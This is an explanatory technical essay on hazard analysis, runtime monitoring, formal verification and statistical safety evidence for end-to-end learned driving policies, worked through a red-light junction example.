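# Completeness of failure analysis and runtime hazard mitigation for end-to-end learned driving

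## End-to-end driving policies and the methods of failure analysis

An end-to-end driving policy is a trained neural network, or a group of networks trained together, that turns data from a car's sensors into a planned path or into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The older approach divides this work among separately designed programs that detect objects, predict how they will move, plan a path and follow it. An end-to-end policy learns the whole task together, mostly from recordings of human driving. In failure analysis, engineers write down how a machine could cause harm and what would prevent it, preferably before the machine goes into service. A learned driver is hard to analyze this way because nobody wrote the rules the network follows, so engineers cannot read through them to find a faulty one.

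*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes end-to-end driving as "moving from academic research toward real-world deployment" but does not quantify this shift. Research surveys are also a poor guide to the extent of deployment. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers literature up to June 2026 but excludes proprietary systems whose makers disclose too little for a comparison. Of the twenty representative entries in its table, only PilotNet, a camera-to-steering network from 2016, has a real-road demonstration as its listed evidence. The evidence for most of the others comes from simulators or recorded drives.

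### From sensor data to a path

As a car approaches a red light at a junction at 50 km/h, its driving policy receives new inputs many times a second. Guan and colleagues list these inputs as camera images, radar, lidar (distance measurement by laser), the car's own motion, maps, route commands and, in some recent systems, instructions in ordinary language. The policy needs the route command because the same view of a junction requires different actions depending on whether the car should turn or go straight on.

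An end-to-end driving policy outputs either direct commands, which set the amount of braking and steering, or a path, which is a series of points for the next few seconds that a separate controller follows. Paths are now the most common output in research. They make a policy easier to check because a program can examine the path before the car drives it. At a red light, for example, the program can check that the path ends at the stop line, while a brake command alone would give it much less to compare.

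Kou and colleagues distinguish two forms of policy. A monolithic policy is a single network that covers everything from sensors to actuators. A modular policy keeps named parts, such as perception and planning, with explicit interfaces between them, but its developers train the parts jointly. A modular policy may have an internal output that represents "red signal, 40 metres ahead", but a monolithic policy need not. In a monolithic policy, the signal's colour can affect the vehicle's path by way of a very large number of weights, and an engineer cannot point to where this happens.

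The distinction between the two is less sharp than their names suggest. Some developers train a network to detect lanes or vehicles only as a training aid and remove those outputs from the finished system, as Guan and colleagues note, while others keep them available during driving. An analyst can inspect these outputs in the finished car only if they were kept. Even then, joint training can make it hard to tell which part of the system caused a failure, because a network may rely on the car's own motion or the route command and make too little use of the camera.

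Driving is also closed-loop, so each action changes the next input. If the policy brakes half a second late, the car gets close to the stop line at a higher speed than the human drivers in the training recordings did. The next image is then of a kind that was rare in training, so the next output is less reliable. Errors can compound in this way until the car leaves its route or hits something. In open-loop testing, the tester feeds the policy a recorded drive and measures how far its planned path departs from the human driver's. This does not expose compounding errors, because the policy's outputs do not change the recording. Open-loop testing can also overrate a policy. Once the recorded car has begun to slow for the light, a network that merely continues the current deceleration will match the human driver well without using the light at all.

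### Loss, hazard, failure mode, triggering condition

Now suppose the evening sun stands directly behind the signal. The lamp washes out in the camera image, so the policy plans a path straight through the junction and the car follows it, even though every component works as its maker specified.

The *loss* is the harm itself, such as the car hitting a cyclist who is crossing on green. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) count as a loss anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, so a maker may include traffic offences or a damaged reputation along with injuries. The *hazard* is the state of the vehicle that can lead to a loss. In this example, the car is moving into the junction against a red light. This is a hazard even if the cross street is empty and no loss follows, because Leveson and Thomas require only that it would lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. They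 separate the two because designers can control the car but have little or no control over the cyclist.

A *failure mode* is a way a part or function can go wrong, such as "no stop planned for a red signal". A *triggering condition* is a circumstance on the road, such as low sun, that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour even though nothing is broken.

Whether the maker has to deal with low sun depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker intends the system for. A domain that includes town streets in daylight also includes low sun, unless the maker excludes it, in which case the car would need a way to recognise low sun when it occurs. Driving outside the domain is itself a hazard, one of six that Kou and colleagues list for the motorway system in their case analysis.

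### Three methods at the same junction

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), from the German car industry association (VDA), divides it into seven steps. The team defines the scope, lists the system's elements, assigns functions to them, and identifies how each function could fail, linking causes to effects. It then scores the risks, reduces the worst ones and documents the result. For the junction, one row might list the function as responding to traffic signals, the failure mode as planning no stop at red, the effect as the car entering the junction against the light, and the cause as low sun behind the lamp.

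In a common version of the method, severity, occurrence and detection are each scored from 1 to 10, with a high detection score meaning that the failure is hard to detect. The product of the three scores is the *risk priority number*. With illustrative scores of 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, the row comes to 210. A frequent nuisance with severity 3, occurrence 10 and detection 7 also comes to 210, so the number is a way to rank work to be done, not a measurement of danger. The occurrence score is particularly uncertain for software because, as VDA notes, software lacks the reliable failure probabilities that exist for hardware.

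Fault tree analysis (FTA) works in the opposite direction, from an effect back to its causes. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the analyst starts with one undesired event, called the top event. Suppose it is "the car enters the junction on red". An OR gate below it joins two branches, either of which is enough: the policy plans no stop, or it plans a stop but the brakes do not achieve it. The first branch divides again. Low sun alone may be enough. A lorry hiding the near signal is enough only if the junction has no second signal on the far side, so an AND gate joins those two conditions. The analyst then reads off the tree the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that bring about the top event. Low sun is a cut set by itself, and the lorry and the missing second signal together form another.

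System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the car as a set of control loops. Leveson and Thomas give four steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the control loops, identify when each control action would be unsafe, and work out how that could happen. At the junction, the policy is the controller, braking is the control action, and the camera images and measured speed are the feedback. An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types of unsafe control action.

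| Type | At the junction | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The policy commands no braking while the light is red and the car can still stop at the line | Car enters on red |
| Provided when unsafe | The policy commands hard braking at a green light with another car close behind | Too little distance to the car behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The policy commands braking only when the car can no longer stop at the line | Car enters on red |
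| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The policy releases the brakes while the car is still rolling towards the line | Car enters on red |

Braking that is too weak belongs in the second row, since the policy provides the action but does so incorrectly. The context has to be the true state of the road. "The policy commands no braking because it has classed the light as green" is a faulty entry because it mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes.

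The last step identifies the causes as *causal scenarios* (called loss scenarios in the handbook). Many concern the process model, the controller's internal representation of what it controls. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four problems with feedback. At the junction, feedback could be wrong (a washed-out image), right but misinterpreted (a clear image of a red lamp that the network treats as a tail light), late or missing (a delayed image), or not provided for in the design (a signal mounted so high that no camera covers it from the stop line). In another group of scenarios, the command is correct but the car does not carry it out, for instance because of a brake fault.

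Sources disagree about how differently the methods perform on a learned driver. Kou and colleagues rate STPA as strong at finding hazards that arise when nothing is broken, and FMEA and fault trees as weak. Those ratings are their own judgement, in a paper that proposes an extension of STPA. VDA directs software FMEA teams towards faulty logic and incomplete requirements, neither of which is a broken part. The row for low sun above was also easy enough to write once somebody had thought of low sun, although STPA supplies more prompts for thinking of it.

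### Monitors and fallbacks

Each unsafe control action can be restated as a constraint, for example that the policy must command braking when the light is red and the car can still stop. Engineers can use such a constraint in design and testing, and they can also build a check for it into the car. A *runtime monitor* checks the policy, its inputs or its planned path during driving and can trigger a response. One monitor might use *out-of-distribution detection*, which tests whether an input differs from the training data, and raise an alarm at the glare without using any information about traffic lights. Another might use a separate detector to identify the signal's color and reject every path that crosses the stop line on red.

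The *fallback* is what takes over after a rejection, whether a simpler planner, braking, or a human driver. A *minimal-risk manoeuvre* is an automatic manoeuvre, such as pulling over, intended to bring the vehicle to a stable stop. FMEA-MSR (for monitoring and system response) extends FMEA to this stage. As VDA describes it, the team estimates how often a malfunction will occur while customers use the car and how well the car can monitor it, then checks whether a warning or a fallback level covers it.

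A monitor must detect a failure early enough for the car to respond. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop, and half a second of delay adds another 7. Even a correct alarm comes too late to keep the car out of the junction if it is raised 15 metres before the stop line.

The monitor also has to be right often enough, which is measured by its detection rate and its precision. Suppose the policy would run the light in 10 of 1,000 approaches to a red light, and the monitor raises 40 alarms, 8 of them in those 10 cases. Its *detection rate*, the share of real hazards that it catches, is 80 per cent. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real, is 20 per cent. (Machine-learning papers usually call the detection rate "recall", which could be confused here with vehicle recalls.) False alarms can be dangerous, because a fallback that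 brakes hard without cause in front of a close follower commits the unsafe control action in the second row of the table.

With a monitor in place, the policy's failure to plan a stop leads to the top event only through an AND gate, which also requires the monitor to miss the error. If the policy errs once in 1,000 approaches and the monitor independently misses one error in 100, both fail together once in 100,000 approaches. Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose that half of the policy's errors come from glare, and that the monitor uses the same camera and misses all of those. Both then fail together about once in 2,000 approaches, roughly fifty times as often. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats two safeguards at once. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard against it exists, because in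 the worst case the safeguard does not work.

### What "complete" can mean

People who call such an analysis complete may be making any of three claims.

The weakest form of completeness is that the analysis names every kind of harmful outcome. A short list of broad hazards can cover a great deal, since "the car enters the junction on red" includes all red-light running, whatever the cause. Leveson and Thomas advise regrouping a list of more than about seven to ten hazards. They also call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim is plausible, because an action is either absent or present, and one that is present can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim applies only to the categories. An analyst can fill in all four rows for braking without realising that low sun is a problem, and the table will have no rows for a control action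 missing from the diagram.

To say that the analysis names every cause is a much stronger claim, and the method guides do not make it. VDA states that identifying all risks is impossible and that FMEA does not guarantee completeness, since it covers only the systems, processes and functions known at the time. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those that the analyst considers realistic. Leveson and Thomas give "Etc." as the last entry in their list of reasons why an aircraft's brake controller might receive no signal of touchdown.

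The remaining claim is that the named causes account for nearly all of the risk. The risk from each cause is its frequency, in occurrences per million kilometres, multiplied by its average harm per occurrence. Coverage is the total risk from the named causes divided by the total risk from all causes. An analysis of red-light running that names ten causes and misses a thousand very rare ones may have a coverage of 99 per cent, while one that names the thousand but misses low sun may have poor coverage. This sense of completeness matters most for deciding whether to put the car on the road, but it is the hardest to check from the analysis itself, because the total risk includes causes that nobody has named.

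## Why a list of failure modes cannot be proved complete

To prove that a list of failure modes includes every cause, an analyst would need a definition of failure, a description of every situation the car can encounter, and an argument that each failing situation belongs to some entry on the list. A single broad entry such as "the policy plans an unsafe path" would make the list trivially complete but would not help engineers find what to repair. There are several theoretical arguments that no list of specific causes can be complete, some much stronger than others.

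### Three mismatches between the methods and the network

In *HySAFE-AI* (2025), Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia argue that FMEA and fault trees are poorly suited to a learned driver. They analyse a design that combines two published driving models, one with 8.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The first mismatch is "abstraction incompatibility". FMEA and fault trees deal with parts that are in one of a few states, such as a valve that is open or stuck. A neural network turns the camera image into a long series of numbers called a latent representation, and a failure there is a statistical shift in those numbers. Suppose one of the numbers rises with the evidence for a red lamp. Glare might lower it from 0.9 to 0.6, but no particular value marks the point of failure.

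Engineers can still define failures of the whole policy by its output, because a planned path either crosses the stop line or does not. They similarly set thresholds for mechanical parts that degrade gradually, such as the minimum thickness below which a brake pad counts as worn out. But the mismatch means that analysts have no ready-made list of internal states from which to identify the causes of failures.

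A programmer can record every multiplication between the image and the path, or change one thing in the image and run the network again. If removing the glare restores the planned stop, the glare caused the failure in the sense that FMEA needs. Pitale and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim, under "causal opacity", that traceable chains of cause and effect do not exist where millions of parameters interact. The programmer still lacks a short account of the steps in between that would also hold for other images. Experiments can confirm a proposed cause, but they do not supply the list of causes to try.

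The remaining mismatch, "temporal dynamism", is that the policy's behaviour depends on the sequence of inputs and on the surroundings. A policy that uses the last two seconds of video may treat the same image of a junction differently if a lorry hid the signal a moment earlier. Analysts can list such failures. STPA has a category for actions that come too early or too late, and Pitale and colleagues include mispredicted motion in their own failure table. But the number of cases grows because analysts now have to classify histories instead of single images.

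This explains why a network's structure helps an analyst less than a braking system's parts list does, but it doesn't prove that a complete list of failure modes is impossible. Pitale and colleagues adapt FMEA and fault trees instead of abandoning them, and they describe their examples as not exhaustive.

### No full specification of correct driving

An ordinary component fails when it does not do what its specification requires. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) shows why this definition does not work for automated driving. In its example, a fault limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. This is a hazard with a human at the wheel, because the driver expects the car to brake harder in an emergency. An automated driving system that detects the fault can slow down and leave longer gaps. If its makers also designed it to avoid braking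 harder than 3 metres per second squared for comfort, it will rarely need more than 4. So whether the fault is a hazard depends on how the system drives in general.

According to Warg and colleagues, an automated driving system is meant, roughly, to drive safely from one place to another, and it is hard to turn this goal into well-defined unsafe behaviours. They consider rules such as obeying the speed limit, but a car can obey the limit and still hit someone, or exceed it without causing an accident. They see no easy way to show that a set of such rules is complete, or that following them would produce safe driving.

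Timing makes the definition even harder. Warg and colleagues describe a car with an automatic emergency brake that has a pedestrian in front of it and a heavy truck close behind. No obvious specification of the brake avoids both collisions. An automated driver might have avoided the dilemma by slowing down earlier. If so, the error came several seconds before the braking that an analyst would examine.

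Recordings of human driving do not fill this gap. Training by imitation rewards a path for being close to the human driver's, but a different path may be just as safe. There are also mathematical models of careful driving, such as responsibility-sensitive safety (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017), but Warg and colleagues object that this one leaves out the frequency and severity of incidents.

The specification problem is a strong argument against a complete list of all failures, but a weaker one against a narrow claim. For example, the rule "the car does not enter the junction on red" is clear enough to test, apart from exceptions such as a police officer waving the car through, and an analyst could try to list every way of breaking it.

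### The number of situations

Even for one rule, the number of possible situations grows quickly. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page of the US standards institute, mentions lighting, rain, fog, pedestrians, animals, other vehicles, road markings and signs as conditions that a self-driving car must handle. Ten such factors with five possible values each give 5^10, or 9,765,625, static scenes.

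Simulating that many scenes is feasible with enough computers. At one minute per scene, a single computer would need almost 19 years, and a thousand computers would need about a week. With five more factors, the thousand computers would need 58 years.

Testers can reduce the work by covering combinations of only a few factors at a time. In *pairwise coverage*, every pair of values of any two factors appears together in at least one test. Two factors with five values each have 25 pairs of values, and each test contains only one of them, so the set needs at least 25 tests. That minimum is enough for up to six such factors. Ten factors need a few dozen tests, whereas testing every combination of their values would take almost ten million.

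Most combinations of three or more factors remain untested. Ten factors form 120 groups of three, and each group has 125 combinations of values, which makes 15,000 triples. One test contains 120 of them, so 40 tests contain at most 4,800, less than a third. Suppose the policy runs a red light only when the sun is low, the road is wet and a lorry hides the nearer signal. A pairwise set includes every pair of these conditions but may never include all three together, in which case every test would pass.

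The evidence for stopping at small combinations comes from conventional software, where nearly all recorded failures came from interactions among relatively few parameters. NIST considers combinatorial methods especially suitable for autonomous vehicles because they test combinations efficiently. But the pattern may not hold for a trained network. A conventional program often fails at a branch whose condition involves a few variables, whereas in a network a great many pixels can influence every output. The guarantee also covers only the factors and values on the tester's list, so it excludes a fog density between two of the five levels and any factor that nobody included, such as the position of the sun relative to the lamp.

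In closed-loop driving, each starting scene can lead to many possible histories. If only two next scenes are possible each second, a 20-second approach to a junction has 1,048,576 histories from each starting scene, or about ten trillion from all starting scenes. The tester also cannot choose freely among these histories, because the policy's own braking and steering help determine the next scene. Warg and colleagues make the same point about exposure, the share of driving time a car spends in a given situation. For a human-driven car, analysts can take exposure from statistics on typical use. For an automated car, exposure depends partly on the system's earlier decisions, so a retrained policy may meet a different mix of situations than its predecessor did.

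A large number of cases does not rule out a proof. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding every pair. A proof about a driving policy would likewise have to cover whole ranges of inputs at once.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification of a neural network starts from a set of inputs and a property of the output. A program then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample.

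Many of these programs work on networks built from ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose a toy network has one input *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2*x*). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest form of *bound propagation*, which carries a range of values through the network layer by layer, gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two terms are never positive together. If the safe limit is 1.5, the network is safe, but the bound is too loose to prove it. Splitting the input range at 0.5 fixes this, because one term is zero in each half and the bound shrinks to between 0 and 1. This kind of bound may be too wide but is never too narrow, so a bound within the limit proves the network safe, while one that exceeds the limit is inconclusive.

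In a larger network, splitting can produce too many cases to check. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 300 undecided units have about 10<sup>90</sup> possible patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that the problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a test set that illustrates the reason. It is built from logical formulas made of many clauses, each joining three true-or-false conditions with "or". Solving a formula means finding out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all its clauses. For each formula, the test set has a small ReLU network that can reach a certain output exactly when such an assignment exists. A verifier that was fast on every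 ReLU network would therefore solve all these formulas quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

Worst-case hardness does not mean that every trained network is hard to verify. The competition still uses a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2025 the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each property.

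The largest network in the 2025 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to be proved for it involved input changes that ranged from altering a single pixel to slightly altering all 150,528 input values. Its inclusion does not mean that the tools proved these properties. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since another network had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Transformers, the type of network behind many recent driving models, appeared in a much smaller form, with two or three layers. They worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels and classified only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The task was to prove that the classification stayed the same when each pixel value changed by at most 1/255.

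Properties of this kind concern only the neighbourhood of one image, so they have no bearing on a different junction. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) explains that enlarging the neighbourhood does not solve this, because a set of pixel changes wide enough to turn day into night also allows images that no camera could produce.

### A proof for a steering network

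Ghalan and colleagues tried to verify something closer to actual driving. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, two on a highway and two on an arterial road. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The car drove at a constant 32 km/h, and the networks controlled only the steering.

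For each position along the road, the researchers rendered a clear image and a degraded one, then blended the two. A number *s* between 0 and 1 set the strength of the disturbance, so the verifier had to handle one variable per position instead of thousands of pixels. Splitting the range of *s* into 16 pieces at each position tightened the bounds.

They then set a safe limit on steering error. The car had 0.668 metres of room on either side of the lane. A constant steering error *e*, in radians, moves a car sideways by about *v*²*T*²*e*/2*L* in *T* seconds, where *v* is the speed and *L* the distance between the axles. With *T* set to 1.85 seconds, the car stays in its lane if the sustained error is below about 0.84 degrees. A policy passed if the average steering deviation along the route stayed below this limit for every combination of strengths.

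Excluding clear weather, where the comparison is uninformative, the verifier's verdict matched the simulated drives in all six highway cases and four of the six arterial road cases. The highway result is partly due to fitting, because the researchers chose *T* from the steering bias at which cars began to leave the lane there. They used the same value on the arterial road. In both mismatches, the verifier rejected a policy that had stayed in its lane in simulation. The proof allowed the fog or darkness to vary freely from one position to the next, but the simulated drives did not.

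The verifier also found apparent failures between the test conditions. On the arterial road, the policy trained only in clear weather had a steering bias of 0.37 times the limit in low sun at full strength, but 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60. In fog, the bias rose from 0.69 times the limit at full strength to 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. The policy would have passed in both cases if it had been checked only at full strength. The simulated drives do not confirm these intermediate failures. The car left its lane in fog and in low sun, but on laps run at full strength, where the calculated bias was within the limit. Ghalan and colleagues leave closed-loop tests at the intermediate strengths to future work.

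Such a proof covers only the set of images that somebody has declared. The study could not include rain because the simulator renders it with a random element, and it lists glare as a future extension. Its "low sun" condition is a road in shadow. The measurements also exclude the junctions on the arterial road. The proof therefore does not cover the sun behind a traffic light or any decision to brake. Verification can determine whether a named disturbance breaks a stated property, but it does not identify the disturbances missing from the declared set.

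A proof about closed-loop driving needs a mathematical model of the network, the vehicle and its surroundings. Researchers are working on such proofs for simpler systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that applied four tools to 12 problems with neural networks as feedback controllers. For a car in town traffic, the model would have to include how pedestrians and other drivers respond, and any proof would be only as reliable as that part of the model.

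### Completeness over outcomes

Warg and colleagues address the completeness problem by listing outcomes instead of causes. In their method, a manufacturer first defines consequence classes, such as light injury or death, and sets a maximum frequency for each. These limits form the *quantitative risk norm*. The manufacturer then sorts all possible incidents into types, and each type becomes a safety goal with its own maximum frequency. The set of goals is acceptable if, in every consequence class, the contributions of all incident types add up to less than the class's limit.

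The table applies this to collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The speed ranges and the split of slow collisions into 70 per cent light and 30 per cent moderate injuries come from an example by Warg and colleagues. The other figures are illustrative. All frequencies are per billion hours of driving.

| Incident type | Maximum frequency | Light injury | Moderate injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
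| Collision below 10 km/h | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Collision at 10 to 70 km/h | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Limit for the class | | 20 | 10 | 3 |

If society lowered the limit for moderate injuries to 7, the manufacturer would have to reduce the maximum for one of the two incident types.

This classification can be complete by construction. Every impact has some speed, so a set of speed ranges with no gaps covers every impact. The table is incomplete because it has no row for collisions above 70 km/h, but anyone can spot that gap without knowing how the policy works. Categories for what the car hits can be complete in the same way if the last one is "anything else".

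Warg and colleagues leave some questions open. Incidents that the car induces without being hit, such as a crash between two drivers who swerve to avoid it, are harder to define. For incidents with more than two parties, they only surmise that a sum of two-party incidents is sufficient. They do not say what frequencies society should accept, and they warn that a total can hide an unacceptable distribution, for example if all the permitted deaths were of children.

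### Why completeness does not pass down to causes

A failure analysis can remain complete for part of the way from outcomes to causes. The top two branches of the red-light fault tree are logically exhaustive, because either no stop was planned or a planned stop was not carried out. In a modular policy, an analyst can divide the first branch again by whether the perception module reported the red signal correctly. Warg and colleagues give a similar example, a requirement that perception and prediction should not overestimate the area free of pedestrians more often than a set frequency, whatever the cause.

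The logical divisions run out once the question becomes why perception missed the signal. Glare, a dirty lens and an unusual lamp are possible causes, but there may be others, and adding "any other reason" completes the list without identifying them. This point comes sooner in a monolithic policy because it has fewer internal outputs on which to base a division.

The budget has the same gap. Suppose engineers estimate that glare, hidden pedestrians and late braking together cause 3.5 collisions per billion hours in the range of 10 to 70 km/h. The maximum is 5, so the policy meets the goal only if all other causes contribute less than 1.5. The classification ensures that a collision from an unknown cause counts against the right budget once it happens, but it does not limit how often such collisions happen. Warg and colleagues do not claim that it does. They set safety goals without analysing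 situations, but still expect engineers to analyse scenarios and failure modes when designing a system to meet those goals.

A manufacturer could instead measure how often each outcome occurs, which requires a great deal of driving but no list of causes. Similarly, a runtime monitor can check whether the planned path will hit something, regardless of why the policy chose that path, but the monitor is still exposed to common-cause failures.

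## Estimating the danger that remains unseen

A manufacturer that cannot prove its list of failure modes is complete can still estimate how much risk lies outside the list. It can set the list aside, drive the car a long way and calculate how high the crash rate could be. It can also measure how often test drives still turn up kinds of event that nobody has recorded before. Both methods depend on assumptions about the car and the roads that are harder to justify for learned driving policies.

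### The rule of three

Suppose that a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability that it completes *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *p* is very close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>. The tester rejects any value of *p* for which this probability is below 5 per cent. The highest value not rejected satisfies e<sup>−*pn*</sup> = 0.05, so *pn* = 2.996 and *p* is about 3/*n*. So *n* miles without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate per mile, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

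*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, because one crash can kill several people, so the same test for fatal crashes requires a slightly longer distance.

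Less severe outcomes are easier to test for because they are more common. At the human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the same formula gives required test distances of 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles. By 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, far less than today's fleets have, with 11 crashes and no deaths. For deaths, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate, so the record was almost uninformative about the fleet's death rate.

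Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles. A single death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles, because the borderline value of *pn* rises from 3.00 to 4.74. Kalra and Paddock also ask how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent. It would have to record about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

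*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes similar industry estimates of 30 billion miles from Mobileye for a 99.9 per cent improvement over human drivers and 5 billion from Volvo for a 50 per cent improvement. It objects that such models, including RAND's, use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little for the two figures above, because the 275 million miles come from the binomial distribution and the normal approximation works well enough for 96 deaths.

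### What retraining does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes a fixed policy and a fixed mix of roads. Suppose a maker retrains its policy every month, and its fleet drives 20 million miles a month. After 14 months the fleet has driven 280 million miles without a death. That would be enough to bound a single policy's death rate at about the human rate, but here it only bounds the average rate across 14 versions. The newest version has driven only 20 million miles, so the upper bound on its death rate is 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

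With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the parking function leaves the braking code as it was. Retraining can adjust every weight in a network, so a policy that gets better at handling glare may get worse at handling flashing amber lights. The maker can test the new version on recorded and simulated drives, and if it does no worse than the old one, the old version's mileage is still some evidence of the new version's safety. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the tests include the situations in which the two versions behave differently, and nobody has a complete list of those situations. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, consider mileage evidence impractical for mass deployment with frequent software updates.

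The calculation is still useful as a check on overconfidence. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that assuming no change gives the best possible case. A safety claim that fails even under that assumption is too optimistic.

The same contributor finds it unrealistic to judge a car by its mileage alone, since makers have other grounds for confidence before the first drive. Bayesian inference can combine that prior confidence with the mileage. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that their policy causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate, and see a 10 per cent chance that it causes them at ten times the human rate. After 10 million miles without a death, a small fraction of RAND's distance, the probability of the bad case falls from 10 to about 3.6 per cent. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov,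 Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes *conservative Bayesian inference*, a form of this method that simplifies the reasoning in a way that avoids overstating safety.

Most of the saving comes from the initial 90 per cent, which the engineers must justify with their design, tests and hazard analysis. If the analysis has missed an important cause, that figure is too high, and a few million miles without incident may not correct it.

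### The chance that the next event is new

Counting deaths ignores most of what happens on a test drive. Test fleets also record lesser events, such as needless hard braking or a safety driver taking over, and engineers sort these by cause. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited in part to Alan Turing, for estimating the probability that the next observation will belong to a type nobody has seen. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to watching animals in the wild and asking whether the next one will be a new species.

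The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next event will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of events. An event's type is missing from the rest of the record only if it occurred exactly once. The estimate is therefore the share of recorded events whose type would have been new given all the others, and the next event is likely to be of a new type about as often.

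Suppose a fleet has recorded 400 events, and 60 types of cause appear only once. The estimate is 60/400, so the next event has about a 15 per cent chance of having a cause not yet recorded. If the fleet drove 2 million kilometres, it had an event every 5,000 kilometres on average and should meet a new type of cause about every 33,000 kilometres. If another 25 types appear twice, a standard large-sample formula for the estimate's sampling error gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

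The answer also depends on how the engineers sort the events, as the table shows for the same 400.

| Grouping | Types seen once | Estimated chance that the next event is new |
|---|---|---|
| By detailed cause | 60 | 15% |
| Twenty of the single events become one type, "glare" | 40 | 10% |
| The other forty also join broader types that already have entries | 0 | 0% |
| By exact place and time | 400 | 100% |

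The car is equally safe in every row. A manufacturer could get a low figure by using broad categories. In the same way, a list of failure modes would be trivially complete if its only entry were "the policy plans an unsafe path".

Li and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it does not need a fixed set of categories. One of their definitions counts a failure as new if the existing countermeasures would not deal with it. Under that definition, the twenty glare events count as one kind of failure if a single change, such as adding a second signal detector that does not use the camera, would have prevented them all. In practical terms, the estimate is then the chance that the next event will require another fix.

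The definition is harder to apply when the fix is retraining. An engineer can often tell from a second detector's design which cases it covers, but has to test a retrained network to find out. Li and colleagues also require that a failure, once counted as seen, stays seen as the record grows. A retrained policy that loses an earlier improvement breaks this condition.

Testers normally check their results repeatedly and stop when the figure is low enough. This biases an ordinary confidence bound, because a tester who checks often may stop when the figure is low by chance. Li and colleagues construct a bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops. It works like a bet against the claim that the chance of a new failure is at least 1 per cent. In a simplified version, each test session without a new failure multiplies the tester's stake by 1.01, and a new failure wipes out 99 per cent of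 it. If the claim is true, the bet is not profitable on average, and the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever growing twentyfold, so the tester can reject the claim if it does. That takes 302 sessions in a row without a new failure, which agrees with the rule of three, since 3/302 is about 1 per cent. The full method averages over more cautious bets, which lose less when a new failure occurs, and over bets that start at different times, because the chance of a new failure falls as the record grows.

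Li and colleagues tested the method on records of coding agents, where it gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing baseline. Those results do not automatically carry over to driving, because the method assumes that test sessions are independent samples from the conditions of actual use, or differ from those conditions in a known way. Test routes in good weather do not meet that assumption, and a fleet that drives the same commuter road every morning does not produce independent samples.

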